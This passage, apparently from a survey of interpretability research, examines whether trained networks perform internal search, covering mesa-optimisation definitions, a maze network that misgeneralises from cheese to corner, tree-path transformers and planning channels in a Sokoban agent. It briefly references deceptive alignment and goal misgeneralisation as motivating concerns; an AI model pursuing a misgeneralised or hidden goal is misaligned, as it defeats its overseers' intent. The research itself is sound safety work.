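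Readers of Hubinger and colleagues disagree about whether the general version is an optimiser. Some think only a system with a fixed objective qualifies, because the paper consistently refers to *the* base objective and *the* mesa-objective, so a language model that optimises for whatever its prompt specifies, and otherwise optimises nothing, is not a mesa-optimiser. Others reply that the definition concerns what a system is doing now, so the model is an optimiser while it searches, just as people are optimisers even though they change their aims and sometimes have none.

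The broader reading is enough to decide whether a forward pass contains a search, because the objective only has to be present during that pass. The argument about deceptive alignment depends on the objective lasting from one input to the next, or on the network being able to reliably produce it again.

Requiring every search to have a fixed objective would also exclude some of the most flexible ones. In *Searching for Search*, Kees and janus argue that a general-purpose search has to receive its target as an input. Even a system with a single overall goal may need this to use the same search for different subgoals. The part of such a system that searches has no goal of its own, so a researcher has to find the part that supplies the target.

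*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* gives a practical reason to look for an explicitly represented objective. A network may learn one misaligned behaviour because it happened to work in training, but there is little reason to expect other misaligned behaviours that serve the same goal unless the network has compressed its strategies into an explicit objective. The essay therefore suggests that it may be more useful to define mesa-optimisation by whether a network represents values, though it still treats misaligned control as the general problem to prevent.

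It is also unclear how much of an objective a system has to represent. The original planner's preference is built into the instruction to choose the smaller total, not stored in a variable, and changing "smaller" to "larger" would reverse it. On AXRP, Hubinger took a broad view, saying that once a model searches a large space and selects by some criterion, "that criterion has become an objective of sorts".

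But a search's criterion may differ from the objective of the whole system. Suppose a program compares two routes, finds the cheaper one, and then sends the traveller by the other to avoid the crowds. Someone who found the search and assumed that it controlled the output would predict the wrong route.

### Searching for something other than a solution

The planner, A* and gradient descent all search over possible answers or the beginnings of them. Kees and janus warn that a network might instead search over the constraints of a problem, as people often do. If every route on a large map crosses a river, a traveller can begin by looking for bridges. Choosing a bridge eliminates many routes at once, but a probe for represented routes would find none at this stage, because a bridge is not a route. Similarly, a chess player can look for threats that any successful plan has to deal with.

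Some constraints apply to many goals. Most long trips involve booking a flight and getting to an airport, wherever the traveller is going. Much of a search could therefore run without using its final target, which makes the target harder to identify from the candidates.

A network could also search over compressed concepts. Strong chess players remember positions from real games better than novices because they treat familiar groups of pieces as single units, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Such concepts exclude most possible arrangements, so the search space is smaller and more of it is worth considering. The concept of a pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one, also omits the pieces' exact positions. If a network's candidates were combinations of such concepts, a researcher might be unable to translate them back into definite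 positions. Kees and janus expect stronger compression to make candidates harder to distinguish from noise.

A researcher can use a linear probe to test whether a network proposes candidates, but the probe detects them only if they are encoded in a format it can read. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that the network proposes none. The probe could also give a positive result by detecting something that merely correlates with the candidates.

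The network's architecture narrows the possibilities somewhat. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers. Different layers normally have different weights, so a network that evaluates options at several depths has to learn the evaluation several times. Kees and janus think this makes a transformer unlikely to enumerate long lists of candidates. They note that early layers often seem to contain a tentative answer that later layers refine, and suggest that a transformer might alternate between tentative solutions and the constraints those solutions reveal. This is a conjecture about where to look, and it concerns a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning runs many passes and can use earlier text in later ones.

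### Looking for substeps

*Searching for Searching for Search* proposes a definition meant to cover all this variety. A system searches if it starts with some sets of options, repeatedly uses them to produce new sets, and stops when it has chosen a single action. The options may be actions, outcomes or points in between, and the system may handle them singly or in groups. Hudson thinks this covers everything that could reasonably be called search, but concludes that it is "useless" for finding search in a network. The definition gives a researcher almost nothing specific to look for. Even the thermostat seems to qualify, with "up" and "down" as its options and one step to choose between them.

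Under a narrower definition, a researcher might look specifically for A*, which keeps partial routes and adds the length of each to an estimate of the distance left. That could miss a network that has learned an approximation unlike any algorithm people have written down. Hudson argues that a network has to approximate search with a series of heuristics, because a forward pass has a limited number of steps. That holds for searches of unlimited length, but a small, bounded search like the two-route planner's can fit exactly, because it needs only two additions and a comparison.

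Hudson proposes looking for the substeps from which different searches are built, and lists ten of them:

- generating new options
- eliminating options
- evaluating options by giving them scores
- comparing options without scores
- modifying options
- merging several options into fewer
- splitting options into more
- "thinking", which keeps the options but changes how the system considers the input
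- rearranging the options into different groups or a different order
- selecting some options, or the final one

The route planner generates two routes, evaluates them and selects one. Gradient descent mainly modifies a single option, and binary search eliminates options in large groups. A researcher can look for any of these operations without first deciding which complete algorithm the network runs.

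Looking for the substeps of search makes the task more manageable, because "evaluating" has a tighter definition than "search". Finding one substep can also lead to others, since a researcher who finds scores can trace what they refer to and which later computations use them. Hudson suggests tracking the substeps through training to learn when a network begins to search or comes close to it. Even an incomplete result might be useful, for example if it showed that the options being evaluated included deceiving someone.

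The proposal is weakest where it treats a single substep as strong evidence of search, as Hudson does with "evaluating" and "modifying". Every layer of a network modifies something, and a network can evaluate its current position without considering any alternative. The Sudoku network described earlier contained readable information about broken rules but may never have used it. Substeps can also be hard to tell apart, because merging two options gives the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other. A researcher may therefore understand the computation in one case without knowing how it will generalise.

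Finding substeps would also be less useful than finding a whole search. Many researchers hope that finding a search would reveal the goal behind a network's behaviour, or let them replace that goal. Hudson doubts that most implementations of search involve a consistent objective, and a list of options or a single comparison would reveal even less about the network's goal. He presents substeps only as a way to reduce the difficulties, and says that looking for search may not be worthwhile.

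That conclusion is too pessimistic when researchers can connect the substeps to one another. In the route planner, the totals 6 and 4 belong to two routes that the planner represents, and changing either total enough reverses the choice. Together these facts are much better evidence of search than a readable score alone, and researchers can use them without a definition that covers every possible search. If researchers fail to find such a connection in a network, they have ruled out only the kinds of search that their tools could detect.

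## Maze and tree networks: finding a goal representation

The two-route planner stores its destination in memory, and overwriting G with H sends the traveller to H. If researchers could find a stored destination in a trained network and change it with the same effect, they would have located one component of a search. They have come close in a network that moves through mazes and in another that finds paths in trees, but it remains doubtful that either network contains the rest of a search.

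### A maze network with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The mouse started at the bottom left of a randomly generated maze, and reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10. At each step the network received a small image of the maze and assigned probabilities to moving in each of the four directions and to doing nothing. Training lasted 200 million steps over 100,000 mazes, with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

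Heading for the cheese and heading for the corner therefore earned much the same reward in training. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went past it to the corner. The cheese maze is a working version of the maze with the red doors. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds it for newer experiments and traces the design to a 2019 idea of Hubinger's.

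To learn what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the two diverge at a "decision square". Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The larger each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. Removing the cheese-to-corner distance from the model reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

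Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. The figures are better evidence that its behaviour depends on context than that it has goals, because two habits triggered by different layouts would produce the same pattern. The effect of straight-line distance also fits a habit better than a plan, since a planner that favours earlier rewards should be affected by the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues are less sure that straight-line distance has a causal effect than that the number of steps does.

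### The channels that track the cheese

The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image. Its activations form grids, called channels, whose positions correspond roughly to places in the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. Mini and colleagues plotted these activations for mazes with the cheese in different places. Looking at the plots, they found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with the cheese.

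They tested these channels by activation patching, replacing their values with values from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should redirect the mouse when it is not. Over 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the position matched and in 40% when it differed. Two cheese positions can call for the same first move, so the other 60% of swaps did not necessarily fail. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little other information.

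A broader test gave weaker results. Across every open square in 30 mazes, swapping in values from a maze with the cheese in the same position changed the action probabilities by an average of 0.88%, while values from a random maze changed them by 1.26%. The same swaps in 11 other channels chosen at random produced changes of 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis, if entirely accurate, would predict a stronger result, but note that an average can hide a few large changes at pivotal squares.

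They then wrote in a position by hand. Setting one activation in one of the channels to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, picked a target square, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the n correct moves along the direct route there:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited that one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-move probabilities, not rates of reaching the target. If every correct move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the route without a wrong move in 0.647¹⁰ ≈ 1.3% of attempts, although it could still arrive after detours. The edits helped at every distance from the mouse's usual path to the corner, but targets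 far from that path remained harder to reach. Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

### Retargetability as a sign of search

The maze network is partly retargetable, since changing a stored position changes where the mouse goes. Kees and janus suggest in *Searching for Search* that retargetability could reveal a general-purpose search, because such a search takes its target as an input. They also argue that systems that cope well with changed objectives tend to consist of separate modules, so that a fault in one is less likely to break the rest. Gradient descent may favour modules too, because more of the possible weight changes in a tangled network break something and raise the loss. If so, a network's search and the source of its target might be separate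 modules.

John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* turns this possibility into a plan for controlling AI systems. Researchers would find the system's search process and its internal concept of what they want it to pursue, then set the search's target to that concept. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem because people would write the objective in directly, though they would still have to choose a good one. The plan also assumes that the system has a retargetable search and a usable concept of the chosen target.

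Redirecting a system is not enough to establish the second assumption, because a simple reflex can also be redirected. Suppose a robot on an open floor stores the coordinates of a marked spot. It moves right if the spot is further right, left if it is further left, and follows the same rule for up and down. Changing the two stored numbers sends the robot to the new spot every time, which is more reliable than any edit to the maze network. But the robot never evaluates alternatives. A thermostat can be retargeted in the same way, by turning its dial.

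This reflex would fail if walls were in the way, but some other methods that don't compare routes would still work. A program can block off each dead end that contains neither the mouse nor the target, and repeat this until only a single corridor between them remains. This works for any target in a maze without loops, such as the mazes in the cheese experiment, because there is only one direct route between any two squares. The program eliminates squares, which Hudson would count as a substep of search, but it never scores one route against another. Mini and colleagues found where the network holds the cheese's position, but did not work out how later layers combine that position with the walls to choose a move.

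The test can also miss a real search. Readers of Wentworth's essay objected that efficient searches rely on knowledge specific to their goal. If someone changes the destination of A* but its estimate h still measures the distance to the old one, it will extend the wrong routes first. The chess program Stockfish uses heuristics for winning, and much of that knowledge would be useless if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. One reply was that some estimates suit many goals. In a maze, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a usable estimate for any pair of squares. How easily researchers can redirect a search therefore depends on how much of its knowledge is specific to one goal.

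### Climbing a tree from the goal

Researchers know much more about what happens between the goal and the output in the second network. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer to find paths in trees. In a tree, every node has exactly one parent, except the root, which has none. Nodes without children are leaves. Each prompt listed the parent–child links of a 16-node tree in random order, then gave a leaf as the goal, followed by the root. The network had to write out the path from root to goal, one node per forward pass. It had six layers and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

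A transformer moves information with attention heads, which select positions in the input and copy information from them to the current position. This network has one head per layer. Suppose the root, 1, has children 2 and 3, node 2 has children 4 and 5, node 3 has children 6 and 7, and the goal is 6. The first forward pass then works as follows:

1. The first layer copies each parent to the position of its child, so the position of the 6 in the link 3→6 now encodes the whole link. It also copies the goal, 6, to the last position, where the network will produce its answer.
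2. The second layer looks for the link that ends in 6 and copies its parent, 3, to the last position.
3. The third layer looks for the link that ends in 3 and finds 1. The path has already reached 1, so the next node is 3.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. It climbs one level per layer after the first, so six layers can cover at most five links. Linear probes confirmed the copying. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes' score for reading a whole link at the child's position rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it, and the score for reading the goal at the answer position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

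The main causal test is a strict form of patching called causal scrubbing. If the head in layer ℓ does nothing except write down the node ℓ − 1 links above the goal, then its output on a different tree should serve equally well, as long as that tree has the same node at that height. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps and calculated

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where L is the network's loss after the swap, for uniform guessing, and in normal use. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five links. The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the links from the leaves upwards, although preliminary observations suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

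On longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as those of commas, and joins them at the end. Patching those positions had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones. As a fallback, the network identifies the children of the current node and raises the scores of those that are not leaves.

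Whether backward chaining is search depends on whether search requires alternatives. A program that starts at the root has to choose between 2 and 3 and may choose wrongly, but one that starts at the goal never has to choose, because each node has only one parent. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) makes the same point about star-shaped graphs, where tracing back from the goal takes one step per link, with no rival branches to track. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) write in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that for trees in general, "the need for genuine search is largely absent". The network represents the nodes, the links and the goal, and these representations control its output. But in backward chaining it has no competing plans and no evaluation to rank them, so it is not searching by the definition that Taufeeque and colleagues gave in 2024.

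Each attention head compares alternatives only in a limited sense. It scores all the links and selects the best match, but the score only records whether a link ends at the current node. This is search in the sense of looking up a word in a dictionary, and counting it would make almost every transformer a searcher. The network comes closer to comparing options when it uses its fallback, which gives the current node's children different scores. Those scores follow a rule of thumb, since being a leaf is only a rough sign that a node is not on the way to the goal.

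### Graphs with more than one route

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) later trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles instead of trees. In these graphs, a node can have several parents and several routes can lead to the goal. The paper reports that, for each node, the networks store the set of nodes it can reach. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so the number of nodes in a set can double with every layer. Merging is the main method here, whereas Brinkmann's network joined partial paths only when its main method ran out of layers. The analysis identified this merging in the trained networks but not in an untrained one.

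This is closer to search, because the network must determine which of several next steps can lead to the goal. But it only evaluates whether a step can reach the goal. The tests accepted any route, so nothing required the network to prefer a short one. Much of the computation also does not depend on the goal, since the network computes what is reachable from every node at once. With the network's size fixed, the share of successful training runs fell towards zero as the graphs grew.

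A network can also prefer short routes without following routes internally. *Spectral Journey* (2025) finds that transformers that predict shortest paths use distances between learned numerical representations of the graph's links. If such a representation puts neighbouring parts of the graph close together, a network can step to whichever neighbour lies nearest the goal. This resembles the robot's reflex, except that distances in the representation already account for the walls.

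Ma and Sojoudi study depth-first search, which does require alternatives. It follows one branch, remembers the nodes it has visited, and backtracks when the branch fails. They prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out this search by writing down each node it visits, and that it can learn to do so by gradient descent on suitably chosen training data. In their construction, a network with k ≥ 3 layers can also check for the goal up to 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before choosing a branch, which is nine steps for six layers. The backtracking happens in the written trace, over many forward passes. The proofs show what a transformer can learn under their assumptions, but do not establish what existing networks have learned.

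### What a located goal proves

The maze network cannot rely only on memorised routes to the corner, because editing the position encoded in the same few channels redirects the mouse in many different mazes. Some later part of the network must combine this position with the maze's layout.

It is less clear that the channels represent a goal. Mini and colleagues also recorded the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted it while the network ran. The mouse usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not make the mouse seek cheese more. The simplest interpretation is that the channels record where the cheese is, so the edits may have changed where the network takes its target to be without changing what it pursues. Wentworth's plan requires people to change what the system pursues.

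Newer studies of language models leave a similar gap. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to read maps of a grid world from a model's activations. The estimated positions of the goal and the agent were on average less than two squares off, even on 15 × 15 grids. As with any probe result, this does not establish whether the model uses the maps to choose its moves. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found a highly faithful street map of Manhattan inside a transformer trained on random taxi routes, but concludes that a faithful representation does not settle how a network models its world.

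A goal representation found in a network can also explain only part of its behaviour. Someone who concluded from the 11 channels that the network seeks cheese would have wrongly predicted the mouse's behaviour in the 28.6% of decision-square mazes where it did not reach the cheese. The corner also attracted the mouse, and its influence did not depend on any stored position of the cheese.

To find evidence of search, and not only a goal representation, researchers need a task with several routes to the same target, some better than others. They could then look for an internal representation of each route and check whether weakening one makes the network take another. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban allows this test, but trees and mazes without loops do not, because they have only one route to each target.

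## The Sokoban network: a planning algorithm read from the weights

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right around a grid of walls and floor, trying to get boxes onto targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good. A box can often reach a target by several routes, and a bad choice can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in this research are 10 × 10 grids with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets.

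In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on this game with an architecture they named DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Their best version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, which makes nine layers of computation per move. Each run is called a tick. Like the maze network, DRC(3,3) is convolutional, and its activations form channels whose positions correspond to squares on the board. It has 32 channels per layer, or 96 in all. It is also recurrent, so it keeps activations from one tick to the next and from one move to the next, and a calculation can continue over several moves.

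The training is model-free. Nobody gives the network the rules of the game or a simulator in which to try out moves. It receives the board and outputs a probability for each move, along with v, an estimate of the total reward still to come. Training then changes the weights in the direction

(g − v) ∇ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the move it made and g is the reward that followed. A move that turned out better than the estimate becomes more probable. In the later replicas of the network, each step costs 0.1, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, pushing it off again costs 1, and finishing the level earns 10. Nothing in the training rule refers to plans, or to what a push does to a box.

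Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour rather than by inner workings, after asking whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They looked for three properties: handling a vast range of unfamiliar layouts, learning from little data, and performing better when given more time to compute.

On the first property, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set after a billion steps of training. ATreeC, a network with a search tree built into its architecture, solved 57%. But a large convolutional network with no memory between moves solved 96%, so a high score on these levels is weak evidence of how a network computes its moves.

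### Extra thinking time

Researchers give the network extra "thinking steps" by showing it the first board several times and ignoring the moves it outputs, so that only its activations change. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of DRC(3,3) for a 2024 study and report that six thinking steps raise its success rate by 4.7%, with a slight drop beyond 16 steps. A later paper from largely the same group gives the same figure for ten repetitions of the first board, so it is unclear how many steps produced the gain.

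The gain shows that the network was still computing something useful when it would normally have moved, because a lookup table gives the same answer however often it receives the same board. The gain does not show that the network was comparing alternatives. The program that blocks off dead ends in a maze compares no alternatives, but it also needs several rounds to finish and would fail on large mazes if stopped early.

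The 2024 study found that extra thinking time helped more on levels with longer optimal solutions. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in the failed attempts. Thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that A* expanded on the same levels. This could mean that the network does not search, or that it searches very differently from A*.

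The network also takes extra time without any help from researchers. Sometimes the agent walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. Three experiments suggest that most cycles are not accidents:

- Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles.
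- When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- In versions of the network trained with a cheaper penalty for standing still than for moving, standing still replaced much of the walking, while the total number of steps in cycles stayed roughly constant.

The network seems to have learned during training to delay a move until more of its computation is complete. This is better evidence of useful internal computation than the forced thinking steps, because it occurs in normal play. Researchers had to examine the network's internals to find out what it computes in that time.

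### Probing for a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They trained their own DRC(3,3) and asked, for every square of the board, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so they could label a board only after the episode ended.

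Each of their linear probes reads the 32 activations that one layer holds at one square and chooses among five answers, so it needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. These probes did far better than similar probes that read the board itself. Probes that also read the eight neighbouring squares did only slightly better, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at that square.

The answers form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Bush and colleagues show examples in which paths grow forwards from a box, backwards from a target, or in several places at once. In one example, a longer route around an obstacle replaces a shorter one. They interpret this as the network evaluating a plan. The pictures fit that interpretation but don't show why the first route disappeared.

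Both groups also changed the activations to see whether the plan controls the agent. Bush and colleagues did this on 200 levels they had built by hand, while Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult levels from the standard collection. In the second method, p is the direction that a probe reads, h is the list of activations, and α is the reading the researchers want. They replace h with

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p),

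which is the smallest change that raises the reading to α. The results varied greatly between probes:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1) | Interventions that worked, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's steps | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

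The F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. A perfect score is 100. The best case counts a success if the researchers could get the agent to make any of the alternative moves. They added this measure because the interventions rarely made the agent push a box into a place where the box would obviously get stuck.

The third row is another case of information that a probe can read but that has little effect when changed. By contrast, the box-push probe predicts at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead, and changing the information it reads often changes the push. The plan it reads becomes longer and more accurate during thinking steps. When the researchers imposed a worse plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

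In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from this that the network has a plan and uses it. They also concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. They had seen the network replace one plan with another, but had not found it holding two plans at the same time, assigning a value to either, or using a mechanism to choose between them.

### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) revised that conclusion for the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (first released in June 2025 as *Interpreting learned search*). The researchers labelled all 96 channels by hand instead of training probes. In 20 channels, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box from there in one particular direction. Another 10 channels do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The paper calls these 59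 channels path channels. A plan to push a box down twice and then right twice appears as two active squares in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

Of the other 37 channels, 8 mostly mark target locations, 8 hold the agent's next move, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 21.

Some path channels are short-term and cover roughly the next ten steps, while others are long-term and cover steps 10 to 50. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box has to move right across a square and a second box must later move down across it, the network keeps the downward push in a long-term channel until the first push is over, then moves it to a short-term channel.

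To test whether the network relies on path channels to remember its plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the previous values of selected channels and let the network recompute them from the board and its other channels. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased the memory of a random 37 path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as for the 37 other channels. The network therefore remembers its plan mainly in the path channels, though the other channels also matter.

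The researchers then edited channels at 10,000 moments from play to try to make the agent take a different move. They counted a moment as a success if the edit worked for at least one alternative direction, as in the best-case figures for the probes.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next move across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
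| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| 2024 probe for box pushes | 82.5% |
| 2024 probe for agent's steps | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning because they come from channels just before the output, where an edit would change the move even in a network that never planned. The scores for path channels matter more. Their gain over the probe is large for the agent's steps but only 3.8 percentage points for box pushes, which is within the combined margins of error. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes scored lower because they put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The main advantage of single channels is that researchers can read the weights between them to see how one part of a path produces the next.

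### How the network builds a path

The pattern detectors of a convolutional network are small grids of weights called kernels. In DRC(3,3), they feed several intermediate quantities, or gates, that multiply one another. The researchers found that they could simplify the calculation of a layer's activations h at tick n to roughly

hₙ ≈ oₙ · tanh(μ + iₙ · jₙ).

Here o, i and j are gates, each a weighted sum of the board, the layer below and the layer's own earlier activations, squashed into a limited range. The constant μ replaces a further memory whose removal lowered performance by about 21%. Removing any one of the three gates left the network unable to solve any level.

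The kernels show how the network builds a plan:

1. Kernels that read the board activate a few squares beside the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Extension kernels copy an activation one square further along its direction. They work forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Other kernels pass it to a different direction's channel, which makes a turn. The weights for going straight are larger, so paths tend to turn only where they cannot continue.
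3. Walls, targets and squares next to boxes contribute negative activation, which stops a path from running past them.
4. If a path reaches a dead end, the extension kernels carry the negative activation back along it and erase its last squares. The paper calls this pruning.
5. Where short-term channels propose different directions for the same square, each reduces the others. The strongest suppresses the rest, in what the paper calls a winner-takes-all mechanism.
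6. The agent's channels copy the box's path, shifted to the squares where the agent has to stand, and add a path from the agent to the box. The last channels pick out the next move.

The second and third steps amount to part of a transition model. The kernel for "right" encodes that pushing a box to the right moves it one square right, and the negative activation encodes that a wall prevents this. The network learned both from rewards alone.

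Pruning is easiest to follow on a 20 × 20 level that the researchers built. A path grows backwards from the target and reaches a fork, where it can go straight or turn. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so the path continues straight, turns at a wall and then hits a second wall. Negative activation at the second wall spreads back along the path and weakens it. The other branch at the fork then takes over and meets the path growing from the box. When the researchers made the negative activation at the second wall positive, the network did not backtrack, and its plan went through the wall.

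They repeated this change on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had faded next to a negative square. The change kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers' explanation is that negative activation in short-term channels also serves the winner-takes-all mechanism and helps avoid deadlocks. Pruning therefore explains how distant parts of a plan disappear much better than it explains how the next few moves change.

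To test the winner-takes-all step, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths were visible after the first ticks, with similar activations at the box's square. The path that began downward was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both paths stayed active. The experiment showed two plans active at once and a connection through which one suppresses the other, which the researchers had looked for without success in 2024.

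The researchers also traced this mechanism through training, using the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves (self) and to the other directions (cross). Their measure is

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|).

The measure rose from −1 to +1 by about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the training run. In the finished network, self is about 0.5 and cross about −0.2, which gives 0.7 / 0.7 = 1. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 would also give 1, so the measure shows when the competition took its final form but not when it became strong. In the 2024 study, most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps.

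### How the shorter path wins

The network usually chooses the shorter of two paths, but it doesn't have to compare their lengths to do so, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a box can reach its target by a path of 4 squares or one of 6, and each path grows from both ends by one square per tick.

| After tick | 4-square path | 6-square path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 squares missing | 4 squares missing |
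| 2 | complete | 2 squares missing |
| 3 | | complete |

The shorter path joins up first, becomes stronger at the box's square and suppresses the longer one. No activation stores either path's length (4 or 6).

A planner that used the training reward would make the same choice differently, by comparing the total reward for each path and taking the higher one. If this is the last box and the agent is already in position, the 4-square path earns 1 + 10 − 4 × 0.1 = 10.6 and the other earns 10.4.

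The two methods differ if the longer path has a head start. Suppose a researcher writes all but two squares of the 6-square path into the activations and lets the other path grow from nothing. The longer path joins after one tick and the shorter one after two, so the longer one wins. The planner's totals would still be 10.6 and 10.4.

Taufeeque and colleagues did a similar experiment on the real network with paths of 13 and 7 squares. They wrote both paths into the activations, each stopping two squares short of the target. Both reached the target, but the 13-square path arrived with the higher activation, and the network chose it. When they left the long path three squares short and the short path two, the network chose the short one. They conclude that in this case the network favours the plan that is closer to completion, whatever its length. They tested this on only one level, but their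 account of the kernels predicts the result, while a comparison of path lengths does not.

### Larger levels, other seeds and a rediscovery

Understanding the mechanism should also help to repair its failures. The original network solves the backtracking level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40, because the activations fade as a path gets longer. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update the recurrent activations by a constant, and the network then solved the 40 × 40 version. The part that normally turns activations into moves accepts only 10 × 10 boards, so they replaced it with a small probe.

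The paper's main text gives the constant used in the repair as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 worked and that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than strengthening all the recurrent kernels. The repair's success supports the diagnosis that long paths fade, but it does not show that the extension kernels specifically are the cause.

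The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves on to another and then returns to the first, and the researchers do not know how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar structures. The researchers labelled the networks' channels automatically by how well each one predicted future moves. On average, the five networks had 27 box channels and 7 agent channels, with both short-term and long-term plans. All five had the extension kernels. The paper's main text says they all had the winner-takes-all mechanism too, but its appendix says that most of them show the characteristic pattern. Training this architecture on this game therefore regularly produces the algorithm. Taufeeque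 and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer, or the same architecture on another game, might learn something different.

In October 2026, Du and Chung (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks form internal plans. The agents had no internet access, and the researchers withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues. Because the study addressed the same planning question in the same game, it adds no evidence about planning in other kinds of agent.

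Du and Chung's results show which of the earlier paper's findings are easy to reproduce. They divided those findings into 11 criteria: four about information that probes can read, four about how plans form and change, and three about interventions. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of them. The agents did best on the probe criteria and failed to discover that plans grow from both boxes and targets. Chung also worked on the earlier paper, so the criteria are not an independent standard for planning. None of them requires the network to have an internal quantity that ranks competing plans. The closest requires it to revise a plan when its route is "infeasible or inferior", and a network could meet that criterion by dropping blocked routes.

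### Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser

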